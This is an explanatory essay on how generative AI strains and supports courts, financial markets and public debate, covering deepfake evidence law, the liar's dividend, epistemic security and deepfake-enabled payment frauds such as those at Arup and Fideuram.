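# AI and the shared information that courts, financial markets and public debate rely on

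## What courts, markets and public debate need from shared information

Courts, financial markets and public debate depend on information that their participants did not gather themselves. Jurors did not see the events in dispute, most shareholders have never visited the company's factories, and few voters attend council meetings. They rely on a shared information system, meaning the records, channels and checking procedures that many people use to settle what is true, who owns what or what the public thinks. Examples include court files, land registers, company accounts, bank ledgers, newspapers and opinion polls.

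Since the early 2020s, software has been able to write fluent text and make convincing pictures, voices and video on request. This could weaken shared information systems, for instance by making forgery easier. It could also strengthen them, since the same software can compare documents, flag unusual payments or help a person without a lawyer set out a claim. Either effect works through the ordinary steps institutions use to take in information and act on it.

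### A recording, a company report and a local fact

Suppose a bystander films a street fight on her phone. She gives the file to the police, who store a copy and log everyone who handles it (the chain of custody). A prosecutor decides to use the recording and shares it with the defence. Before the jury sees it, he has to show that it is what he claims it is. In US federal courts, he needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine, and the bystander's testimony is often sufficient. The defence can cross-examine her or call an expert. Twelve jurors then weigh the film against the other evidence and vote. The court records the verdict, and prisons, employers and later courts treat it as settled.

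A company report starts with records such as invoices and counts of warehouse stock, which accountants turn into totals. An outside auditor checks a sample of the entries against bank statements and the goods on the shelf. In the United States, the chief executive and the finance chief sign the report and risk prison if they knowingly certify a false one. The company files it with the securities regulator, which puts it in a public database. Analysts and traders read it and buy the shares if they seem underpriced or sell them if they seem overpriced, and the price moves until the orders balance. A pension fund abroad values its holdings at that price, even if it never reads the report.

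For example, a town council gives a road contract to the mayor's brother-in-law, and the contract appears on page 80 of the agenda papers. A reporter whose job is to read agendas notices the name, looks up who owns the firm and calls the mayor for comment. Her editor checks the story and prints it. The radio repeats it, residents argue about it online, a rival candidate puts it on a leaflet and the mayor responds. Some weeks later, several thousand people vote with the contract in mind. If nobody had read page 80, they would have voted without knowing about the contract, even though no one had lied to them.

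### Four functions

Courts, financial markets and public debate all need the same four jobs done. One is authenticating records, or showing that a record is what someone claims it is. The chain of custody, the auditor's samples and the reporter's call to the mayor all do this. Authentication does not establish that the contents are true, since a genuine company report can contain a false number.

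Institutions receive more submissions than anyone can read, so they have to decide which deserve attention. Prosecutors drop weak cases, regulators pick which complaints to pursue, and editors throw away most press releases. Many of these filters rely on signs of effort. A detailed ten-page letter was once good evidence that somebody cared enough to spend an evening on it.

Jurors, traders and voters combine independent judgements, which can make the group more accurate than any one member. If eleven people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote among them is right about 92 per cent of the time. If all eleven copy their answer from one source that is right 70 per cent of the time, the vote is no more accurate than that source. Mistakes that many people make together because they share a source are called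 correlated errors.

Finally, somebody has to pay for new information. Reporters need salaries, analysts need trading profits or clients, and auditors charge fees. Funding this work is difficult because facts are expensive to find but almost free to copy. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that a truthful account of Roman history takes years of work in Latin, Greek and archaeology, while a made-up one takes an afternoon and no checking. He concludes that truth loses out when information flows freely, unless societies fund institutions such as universities, newspapers and courts to look for it.

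In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Emilio Ferrara (2026) explains why easy fabrication puts pressure on such arrangements. He writes that institutions built their routines for a world in which "certain proofs were costly to fabricate and therefore informative". He identifies four habits: accepting a familiar face or voice as identification, treating plausible paperwork as scarce, assuming that a human can look at everything important, and expecting a correction to reach the people who saw the original claim. The first two concern authentication, the third concerns sifting, and the fourth depends on what game theorists and philosophers call common knowledge.

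### Common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, and common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the idea of common knowledge in 1969 to explain conventions, and the mathematician Robert Aumann formalized it in 1976.

The extra layers of knowledge about what others know matter whenever people want to act together and would lose by acting alone. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein imagined two players who gain from a bold move only if both make it and conditions are right. When conditions are right, one player's computer notifies the other's, and the two computers then confirm each other's messages until one gets lost, which happens with some small probability each time. Each player sees how many messages came in but cannot tell whether the last one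 sent arrived. With the payoffs Rubinstein chose, this doubt means that rational players who stay cautious when no message has come also stay cautious after one message, after two, and so on, even after a hundred confirmations. An announcement that both players hear in the same room would solve the problem.

Money depends on shared expectations. A shopkeeper takes a banknote because she expects her supplier to take it, and the supplier takes it because he expects the same of others. In a December 2024 interview with the International Monetary Fund, Harari called money the most successful story ever told and said that "when people stop believing in the story, everything collapses". Even a customer who is sure that her bank is sound has a reason to withdraw her money if she thinks other customers are about to withdraw theirs. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*,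 describes how false rumours about Britain's Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp in 2019 and led people to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent.

Law needs common knowledge too. A driver keeps to her side of the road because she expects oncoming drivers to keep to theirs. A lender makes a loan because he and the borrower both know that a court would enforce the debt, and each knows that the other knows. This is one reason why governments publish statutes and courts give judgment in public. A rule that each citizen had learned in private would do much less to coordinate their behaviour. In public debate, too, a correction settles a matter only if people can assume that their opponents have seen it. Ferrara argues that tailoring messages to small groups undermines this assumption, since the groups may never see each other's claims or the rebuttals.

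### The AI terms

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A language model is a generative AI trained on text, and it writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by sending messages, trading or moving money. A deepfake is a recording or image made or altered by AI that passes as genuine.

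*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, attributes the new risks to realism, low cost, fine control over the output, and the ability to act through tools. It puts human detection of synthetic content at 62 per cent and calls that near chance, although guessing would score 50 per cent when half the items are genuine. It gives the price of small versions of leading models as less than one dollar per million tokens (words or pieces of words), so a thousand-word letter costs well under a cent. The survey treats tool use as the turning point, because harm can then come from what a system does as well as from what people believe after reading its output. It counts more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools to agents through a single connection standard.

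### Harari's argument and the first objection to it

The best-known statement of the worry is Harari's essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which *The Economist* published on 28 April 2023. Its argument, set out as premises, is roughly as follows.

1. Money, law and human rights are cultural artifacts. People made them by telling stories and writing texts, and shared belief keeps them going. More than 90 per cent of money is not even paper, only data on computers.
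2. Institutions of this kind therefore depend on language. Democracy above all "is a conversation".
3. AI can now generate and manipulate words, sounds and images, and may come to outdo the average person at telling stories and drafting laws.
4. It can do so in bulk while adapting to each listener, even to the point of false intimacy. Arguing back is a waste of time, because a bot's declared opinions are not worth changing.

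Harari concludes that AI could wreck or take over human institutions without physical force. He calls for safety checks before companies release powerful systems, and for a law requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. He was blunter at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said, "If laws are made of words, then AI will take over the legal system."

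That inference skips a step, because institutions consist of enforcement, procedure and physical checks as well as words. Anyone can already write a page that reads like a statute, but it binds nobody until a legislature passes it. No shop will accept a bank balance that someone typed into a spreadsheet. Bailiffs seize goods, a tax office demands payment in the national currency, auditors walk round the warehouse, and officials count paper ballots while the parties watch. Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, a newsletter piece and a slight source, uses one of Harari's own examples against him. It argues that printing made it cheaper to spread lies about witches, but people supplied the lies, the demand and "the machinery of enforcement".

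The objection narrows Harari's argument but doesn't refute it, because enforcement also depends on words. A bailiff acts on a written order and a bank clerk on an instruction. A well-made forgery can have the same effect as the real thing if nobody confirms it through a separate route, but it has little effect if someone does. The danger therefore depends on how often people act on a document, a voice or a face without further checks, which differs a good deal between a murder trial and a routine invoice.

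Institutions are more than text, but AI may still damage them. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) start from a view close to the objection, that institutions draw their power from a hierarchy of authority, a framework of roles and rules, and legitimacy. Yet their conclusion is as pessimistic as Harari's. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AI erodes transparency, cooperation and accountability in the courts, universities, the press and civic life. On this account, ordinary use of AI inside an institution can cause the damage, even if nobody forges anything.

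Harari's fourth premise drew a different complaint. The economist Pierre Lemieux replied to the essay on the website Econlib in 2023, mainly to warn against giving the state control over AI. A reader objected in the comments that millions of people already write political material without pay. Lemieux answered that a hundred million bots repeating a claim would make it come to mind more easily. "Attention is scarce, not text," the reader replied, doubting that anyone would read the bots' output. Both have a point, because extra text matters little where a filter screens it out but a lot where staff must read everything that arrives.

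### Epistemic security

A more systematic treatment came before the chatbots. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call a society epistemically secure when it can dependably ward off threats to the processes through which its members produce, pass on, take in and judge reliable information. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.) They describe four kinds of trouble:

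- hostile actors and well-meaning "blunderers" can interfere with decisions more easily than before;
- abundant information spreads attention thin, so that grabbing it pays better than being right;
- closed communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them;
- technology makes it harder to judge whether a given source deserves trust.

The definition concerns processes, so a society could fail to meet it even if most of the information circulating there were true. It also explains why the paper cautions against lists of narrow fixes, since the threats interact and a remedy for one can make another worse.

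Researchers have worked through invented crises with experts in workshops. Seger repeated the exercise for the think tank Demos in September 2025 with 30 participants. The four new scenarios included a bank panic and a legal system that breaks down because nobody can verify digital records. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, Seger (2026) reports the results and says that earlier rounds anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and unrest like the 2024 riots that followed false rumours about an attacker in Southport, England. Such scenarios can show how one failure might lead to the next, but they give no estimate of how likely that sequence is.

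The concept of epistemic security does not assume decline. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* observes that good information has never been easier to obtain, and that in this respect the world is more secure than ever. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) also does not claim that the present state is especially bad, but argues that societies need increasing levels of epistemic security.

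### False content, lost trust and lost function

Writers on the subject often offer evidence of one kind of failure as proof of another. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that society's ability to tell fact from fiction deteriorates as AI-generated content floods in. The increase in AI-generated content and the decline in this ability are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the media-development network GFMD, similarly distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system through which a society knows things.

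False content is the easiest to document, by counting fakes or collecting cases. Ferrara presents a set of incidents from 2023 to 2025 as illustrations, not as a census. The incidents prove that people use AI to deceive, but they can't be used to estimate what share of attempts succeed. A court that catches a forged recording has encountered false content but has still done its job.

Surveys show a loss of trust. According to a figure Seger cites, 43 per cent of Britons believe their government is trustworthy, but people can distrust a government for many reasons unrelated to fabricated media.

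Loss of function means the institution does its work worse. Courts reach more wrong verdicts, prices track company results less closely, or voters never hear about a road contract. Evidence of this loss has to come from outcomes. It can happen even when nobody says anything false, as when a newspaper closes, when a public office receives more honest submissions than it can handle, or when residents mistake a real flood warning on their phones for a scam and stay at home.

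Lower trust can even be an improvement. A viewer who no longer believes an anonymous video until someone vouches for it has adjusted to how reliable such videos now are. Ferrara fears two opposite outcomes, that people will believe convincing fakes and that they will become cynical and reject true evidence along with false. Such cynicism would help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as fake (the "liar's dividend"). A survey that asks people whether they trust online video will not distinguish the cautious viewer from the cynic.

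## Fake recordings in court, and real ones called fake

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test a recording must pass before a US federal jury hears it. A judge who doubts a recording will normally still admit it if a reasonable jury could believe the party offering it (the proponent). Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

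An article in the National Law Review gives the example of a victim who receives threatening voicemails, apparently from a former partner, and emails the recordings to the police. The calls came from a blocked number, and the victim no longer has the phone. The defendant says that someone faked his voice, which commercial software can do from a minute of clear audio. Under Rule 901(b), one way to authenticate a recording is through the opinion of someone who knows the voice. The prosecutor can call such a person, as well as an expert who compares the voicemails with other recordings of the defendant. Even if the judge admits the voicemails, the jurors may disregard them.

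In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement agreement, a federal court in Virginia accepted an audio recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice, although the defendant called the recording a deepfake. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, criticized the decision in a 2026 memo to the committee. He considers such testimony too weak when a party alleges a deepfake, because deepfakes can deceive people who know the speaker.

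### Why cheap fakes weaken genuine recordings

Suppose that jurors cannot tell a good fake from a genuine recording by watching it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, tells them how far to trust what they see:

odds after the recording = odds before the recording × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that such a recording would turn up if the event happened, divided by the probability that it would turn up if the event did not happen. The second probability is essentially how often people fake such recordings.

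Suppose a juror thinks an assault is as likely to have happened as not, which is odds of 1 to 1, and a recording turns up in half of the cases in which there was an assault. If a convincing fake takes a specialist several days to make, one might turn up in only 0.5 per cent of the cases without an assault. A recording is then 100 times as likely to turn up if there was an assault as if there wasn't (50 divided by 0.5). The juror's odds become 100 to 1, so she can be 99 per cent confident that the assault happened. If anyone can make a convincing fake on a phone, and fakes turn up in 10 per cent of the cases without an assault, the ratio falls to 5 and her confidence to 83 per cent.

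Nothing about the genuine recordings has changed. They lose value because the juror cannot separate them from the fakes, and her remaining doubt has grown from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. In a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, that could decide the verdict. How much the change matters depends on the rest of the case:

| Juror's confidence before the recording | After it, with a ratio of 100 | After it, with a ratio of 5 |
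|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 98% |

A recording that confirms other strong evidence loses little. One that has to carry the case alone loses a lot.

Other evidence can make up for the loss. If a second piece of evidence is 20 times more likely if the assault happened than if it did not, and a forger could not have produced both together, the two ratios multiply to 100 and the juror is back at 99 per cent. The phone that made the recording can supply such evidence. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose *Forbes* article Capra reproduces for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, checks whether a suspicious message also appears in the phone's message database, notifications and backups. A screenshot with no matching entries is probably a forgery. Daniel admits that his method can miss a fake photographed on a monitor, because the phone stores a new,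 genuine photograph.

Some sources are also more likely than others to supply fake recordings. A police force that keeps the original file and logs everyone who opens it gives a forger few chances to alter it. An estranged spouse who emails a clip to a lawyer has a motive and an opportunity to fake it. Jurors who learn that deepfakes exist therefore have no reason to lower their trust in all recordings equally.

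### Fakes that came to light

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in California, the plaintiffs asked for judgment without a trial, supporting the request with videos, photographs and screenshots of messages. One video appeared to show a witness speaking in their favour. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared it with a genuine video of the same person. According to extracts from her ruling in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers, the supposed witness spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a speaker would, and moved her mouth out of time with the words. A photograph from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The file data for one video listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required a much later model. Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes and dismissed their case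 for good.

The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Capra calls the video one of the worst deepfakes ever. The case shows that litigants submit fakes and that a judge can catch a clumsy one, but it gives no reason to think she would have caught a better one.

False evidence can also do harm before any judge examines it. A criminal case in Texas, *United States v. Hernandez*, concerned an informant who gave federal authorities false audiovisual material. A grand jury indicted an innocent person based on that material. The government later dropped the charges without giving a reason in the court file, which also contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing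 in January 2026. The federal researchers who traced the case do not say that AI made the material, so the case clearly involved fabrication but only possibly a deepfake.

The advocacy group CivAI says in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* that it knows of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence. This may be because lawyers risk their licences if they knowingly present false evidence. Other possible sources of fake evidence are parties without lawyers, clients who deceive their own lawyers, and informants.

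### Genuine recordings called fake

Someone incriminated by a genuine recording can now claim that a computer made it, and some listeners will believe him because they know that convincing fakes exist. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. They noted that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so warning people about fakes also helps those who want to deny the truth.

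A guilty defendant and an innocent one would both call an incriminating video fake, so by Bayes' rule the bare claim carries almost no information, and a careful juror would not change her mind on hearing it. The guilty defendant benefits because the juror already gives video in general less weight as evidence, because it can be faked. If jurors also give weight to the claim itself, he benefits more than the rate of fakery justifies.

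The best-known test of whether the claim works comes from politics. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician, and the researchers randomly assigned which reply they saw, if any. In some replies the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is real, and in others he urged his supporters to rally against opponents he accused of spreading falsehoods. For comparison, some participants read an apology or saw no reply.

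Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among supporters of either party when participants had read about the scandal in text. They worked better than silence or an apology, but had little effect when participants had seen the scandal on video. The claims also did not lower people's trust in the media generally, which counts against the idea that each false denial reduces the public's shared trust.

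The result for video is reassuring but dated. The researchers ran the experiments before the public could generate realistic video from a typed request, and participants may have believed video because they thought it was hard to fake. A survey also differs from a trial. Survey participants read one short reply and give an opinion with nothing at stake, while jurors hear both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with eleven other people. The experiments show that the tactic can work on voters, but not how well it works on jurors.

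Calling real recordings fake has so far failed in Canadian courts. *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026), a note by the law firm Blakes, describes *R. v. Flett*, in which the accused wanted the court to exclude Snapchat videos of them waving a handgun unless the prosecution proved the videos were real and unaltered. The court said the accused had merely raised the "spectre of AI". It also had testimony that the people in the videos looked as the accused did when arrested. Judges in *R. v. Medow* and *Head v. John Doe* rejected similar claims after comparing the disputed material with the surrounding facts.

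Several American courts have reacted in the same way, though it has sometimes taken considerable work. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had sued after a fight with casino security in Las Vegas said someone had altered the footage to add words he never spoke, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. In response, the police submitted a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino's owner commissioned a report from a forensic analyst, and the judge watched the footage. The claim failed, but rebutting it took far more effort than making it.

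A party can still argue to the jury that a recording is fake after the judge has rejected that claim. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a sexual abuse case, the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the use of a video because the defendant had offered only conjecture that it was a deepfake. He had still argued throughout the trial that the video was fake, and the appeal judges treated that argument as a question of how much weight the video deserved.

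New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Matter of M.S.* in February 2026. The family court case concerned videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The judges held, four to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The room and furniture matched the real home, but the majority gave this little weight because forgers usually start from real pictures and change only what they need to. It also noted that a man who had held the videos was good with technology. Judge Singas, dissenting, complained that any litigant who "cries 'deepfake'" could now force the other side to hire an expert without offering any evidence of forgery.

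The majority's point about matching details is sound but limited, since a forger with access to the house could reproduce the furniture. The dissent worries about the ruling's consequences. The court discarded evidence that a child had suffered abuse if the videos were genuine, but saved an adult from a terrible false accusation if they were fake. The ruling does not settle which happened. A court that demands more proof will accept fewer fake recordings but reject more genuine ones.

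### How often federal judges meet the problem

The rule-makers wanted to know whether such disputes were common enough to justify a new rule. In January 2026, at their request, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed all district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts. Its report of 25 March, included in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, covers 931 replies, a response rate of 45 per cent.

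Only 15 judges said that a litigant in one of their cases had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Ten of them recalled a single challenge across 2024 and 2025, one recalled two, and four recalled three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Most arose in civil cases. The total should be treated with caution because the researchers could trace only four cases, and one of those concerned a zoomed-in clip of a genuine recording at a 2022 trial.

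The survey counts challenges, not fakes. A party can challenge a genuine recording, as in *Flett*, and a fake that fools everyone goes unchallenged. Prosecutors may also drop a case, as in *Hernandez*, or the parties may settle before a judge hears of the dispute. The 15 reports therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of fakes. They do show that open disputes about deepfakes took up very little of the federal courts' time up to the end of 2025.

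A forger would have an easier time in state courts, which the survey did not cover and which handle nearly all divorces, custody disputes and restraining orders. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, take a threatening recording to any courthouse and leave with an order against him, because the judge would "sign every single time". Judges often grant temporary restraining orders before the accused person can respond. Another state judge, Erica Yew of California, believed that deepfakes in court were more common than public reports suggest, but she knew of no central register where courts could report them, and without one nobody can check whether she is right.

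### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee settled on draft Rule 901(c) in 2025 and kept it in reserve in case the problem grows, without inviting public comment, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. Furman reports a version with the following procedure.

1. The party who calls an item a deepfake must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that someone fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI. Saying "it might be a deepfake" achieves nothing.
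2. If that party succeeds, the proponent must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

The draft also requires reasonable notice before trial, so the other side can prepare an answer. It covers items that courts usually accept without a witness, such as newspapers.

In the voicemail case, the defendant would need evidence such as an audio analysis or proof that he was in surgery when the calls came in. If he produced it, the prosecutor could no longer rely on a witness who knows his voice, because a note to the draft says that such knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at this stage. In *Flett*, the defence would have failed at once. In *Mendones*, the odd lip movements and the wrong phone model would have been enough for the challenge to succeed.

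For blanket attacks on all digital evidence, the note relies on powers that judges already have. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to stop a defendant from demonstrating how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in his case. In another case a court set aside a judgment after defence lawyers told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

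The main argument for the new rule concerns its second step. Capra points out that under present law a credible showing of forgery hardly affects admission, because the judge must still decide only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. He expects judges to detect fakes better than jurors because judges see many disputes and jurors usually see only one. He adds that rule-making is slow. Even if the committee had sent the draft out for comment in spring 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028.

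Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the survey that federal judges have largely adopted this approach already. Among judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82 per cent would require some initial showing. Of the 679 who described what they would require, 42 per cent would ask for modest evidence such as an affidavit, and 35 per cent would accept a reasoned argument. The draft requires evidence, so it would be stricter on challengers than about a third of these judges. Of the few judges who had faced a challenge, eight had required a showing and nine had not.

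That strictness can hurt honest challengers. A defendant who knows he never made a phone call may be unable to prove that the recording is artificial, particularly if the original device is gone and he cannot afford an expert. The draft also does nothing when no opponent is present to object, as in Schlegel's example of the restraining order.

### Draft Rule 707

AI output can mislead a court even when everybody knows that a machine produced it. A program may report that a face in security footage matches the defendant's, or that two paintings are by the same artist. If an expert relies on the program, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the method is reliable. It is unclear whether the rule applies when a clerk who only ran the program presents the result, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

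Draft Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the tests for expert testimony to the output. The proponent would have to show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient data and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The committee published the draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Many people thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, adds a duty to give notice and states that the proponent will ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reached its result.

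Critics disagreed about whether the gap exists. One witness, in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both positions can be correct, because facial recognition and similar tools are AI but not generative AI. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the legal advocacy group WLF, raised a different objection. It argued that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, apparently by allowing parties to do without an expert. The revised draft answers much of that objection by normally requiring one.

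Rule 707 would not have helped in *Mendones* or in the voicemail case. It applies when the party offering the evidence admits that AI produced it, and someone who submits a deepfake claims that it is real.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

In May 2026 the committee decided to wait on both drafts. On deepfakes, Furman's reasons are that there are few examples and that only 15 judges in the survey had met a deepfake challenge. Five of those 15 wanted a change to the rules, compared with 55 per cent of the judges who had never met one. Fifteen people are too few to prove that experience makes judges more relaxed about deepfakes, but their answers do not support the idea that courts are struggling.

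The law professor Edward Cheng argues that courts don't need a special rule for deepfakes, in an essay that Capra summarizes for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Jurors once trusted video because it was hard to forge. If forgery becomes easy, Cheng expects them to trust video less and consider who is presenting it, as they do with a witness's word. They may misjudge the risk for a while, but they also put too much faith in eyewitnesses, and courts generally handle that with cross-examination and experts instead of a special rule. The *National Law Review* article cites a 1988 Florida case in which the court decided whether to admit DNA evidence by building on existing principles, including a standard from 1923, without needing a special rule. For deepfakes, the article recommends training judges and giving them access to technical advisers.

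Capra replies that many fakes could fool jurors while they adjust, and that a general distrust of video would apply to genuine and fake recordings alike. The arithmetic supports his second point. If the ratio started at 5 and judges excluded four in five fakes and one in 20 genuine recordings, the ratio among the recordings that reached the jury would rise to nearly 24. A juror who began undecided could then be 96 per cent confident instead of 83, so the screening would also benefit honest litigants.

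But those exclusion rates are invented, and the whole gain depends on them. If judges cannot tell fakes from genuine recordings, a higher standard of proof excludes both at the same rate and the ratio stays at 5. That could happen, since Kolakowski admitted that she lacked the means to examine the remaining exhibits, and detection software has a poor record outside the laboratory. A stricter rule would help most where the judge can get the original device, a record of who handled the file or an independent expert. In such cases the present rules already let the parties present the same information to the jury, but they do not let a judge exclude a recording merely because she finds it probably fake.

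The committee took up both drafts again in Boston on 15 October 2026, with panels of outside experts. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), specialists from OpenAI and Meta warned that it will become harder to establish whether audio and video are authentic. The panel on Rule 707 had trouble distinguishing AI from ordinary software. The committee appeared split, and the firm suggests the survey's low count may be one reason.

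Canadian judges have received guidance but no new rule. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, as Blakes summarizes it, distinguishes between AI use that a party acknowledges, AI help in drafting documents such as witness statements, and AI use that a party hides or disputes. For disputed items, it recommends familiar questions about where the file came from, who has handled it and what its data show about how it was made. It warns judges not to rely on their eyes alone. They can hold a separate hearing on whether to exclude the item, or admit it and give it less weight.

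Ontario's Civil Rules Committee planned to publish stricter draft rules in late 2026. They are likely to make parties disclose any evidence that is wholly or partly AI-generated, and to presume that evidence with undisclosed AI content is inadmissible. How much evidence the rules cover will depend largely on what counts as "partly" AI-generated. The US committee limited its own deepfake draft to generative AI after law professor Rebecca Delfino warned that a broader term could include ordinary security footage that someone had sharpened with an AI filter.

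## False payment orders and attacks on financial records

A finance clerk who gets an urgent call that seems to come from the head of the company may feel she has only minutes to act, and the money can be abroad before anyone doubts the call. Courts can take more time, because a judge can adjourn a hearing while an expert examines a doubtful recording.

Most money is an entry in a ledger. A customer with €1,000 in her account has a claim on the bank, recorded in its ledger, rather than particular banknotes. When she pays someone, her bank lowers her balance and the recipient's bank raises his. To steal this money, a thief needs a false entry, which he can get by deceiving someone with authority to change the ledger or by breaking into the system that holds it.

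### Where a payment relies on a voice or a face

Suppose a firm owes a supplier €400,000. The order typically goes through five steps.

| Step | What serves as proof of identity |
|---|---|
| A manager or the supplier asks for the payment | An email, a message, an invoice, a voice or a face |
| A finance clerk checks the request, perhaps by talking to the manager | A familiar voice or face |
| The clerk enters the order in the bank's software and a colleague approves it | Passwords, security devices and cryptographic keys |
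| The firm's bank screens the order and lowers the firm's balance | The login and approval from the firm |
| The two banks settle, often through accounts at a central bank, and the supplier's balance rises | Cryptographic keys that identify each bank |

A fraudster can use a cloned voice to deceive a clerk into logging in to the bank and ordering a payment, even though the voice would not get the fraudster past the login. Later checks then find nothing wrong, because an authorized person gave the order.

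A completed payment is hard to undo. The Bank of England's *DLT Innovation Challenge 2025*, a report on new settlement technology, calls it a core expectation of important payment systems that completed transactions cannot be revoked. Otherwise, a supplier could not safely ship goods on receiving payment. But this also means a deceived firm has to persuade the receiving bank to freeze the money before someone moves it on.

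### Arup and Fideuram

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the finance chief in London, about a confidential transaction. According to the Hong Kong police, he suspected a scam until he joined a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

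The employee had reacted sensibly to a suspicious message by looking for better evidence. A video call with several colleagues used to be good evidence, because an impostor would have needed several convincing accomplices. At Arup, the same fraudsters controlled all the apparent colleagues, so having more of them on the call added no independent confirmation.

A larger case became public in September 2026, when Corriere della Sera reported that fraudsters had taken €95 million from Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. In February, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Someone who sounded like a senior lawyer then phoned to confirm it. Forbes Italia's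 *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the chairman knew the lawyer and thought he recognized the voice. The chairman told the finance department to send the money, which left within hours, mostly for accounts in China and Hong Kong.

Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. They recovered about €53 million, but about €36 million disappeared through a chain of accounts into cryptocurrencies. Those sums leave about €6 million unexplained. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who also said AI had produced the lawyer's voice. Both companies declined to comment. No Fideuram executive is under investigation.

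Frauds of this kind are older than voice cloning. In 2016 the Austrian aircraft supplier FACC lost more than €40 million after staff obeyed emails that appeared to come from its chief executive. The frauds at Arup and Fideuram also began with written messages that could have been produced without AI. AI seems to have mattered later, when the victims wanted confirmation.

### What fraud statistics can show

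UIF (2026), Italy's financial intelligence unit, cites an Interpol estimate that online fraud cost more than $400 billion worldwide in 2025, while Italian police recorded just over €269 million. On these figures, Italy would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the world's online fraud losses, although it produces about 2 per cent of the world's output. This is most likely because police records capture a small part of what a global estimate tries to include. The €95 million that left Fideuram was about a third of Italy's recorded total for the previous year, so a few large cases can also substantially change the national figure.

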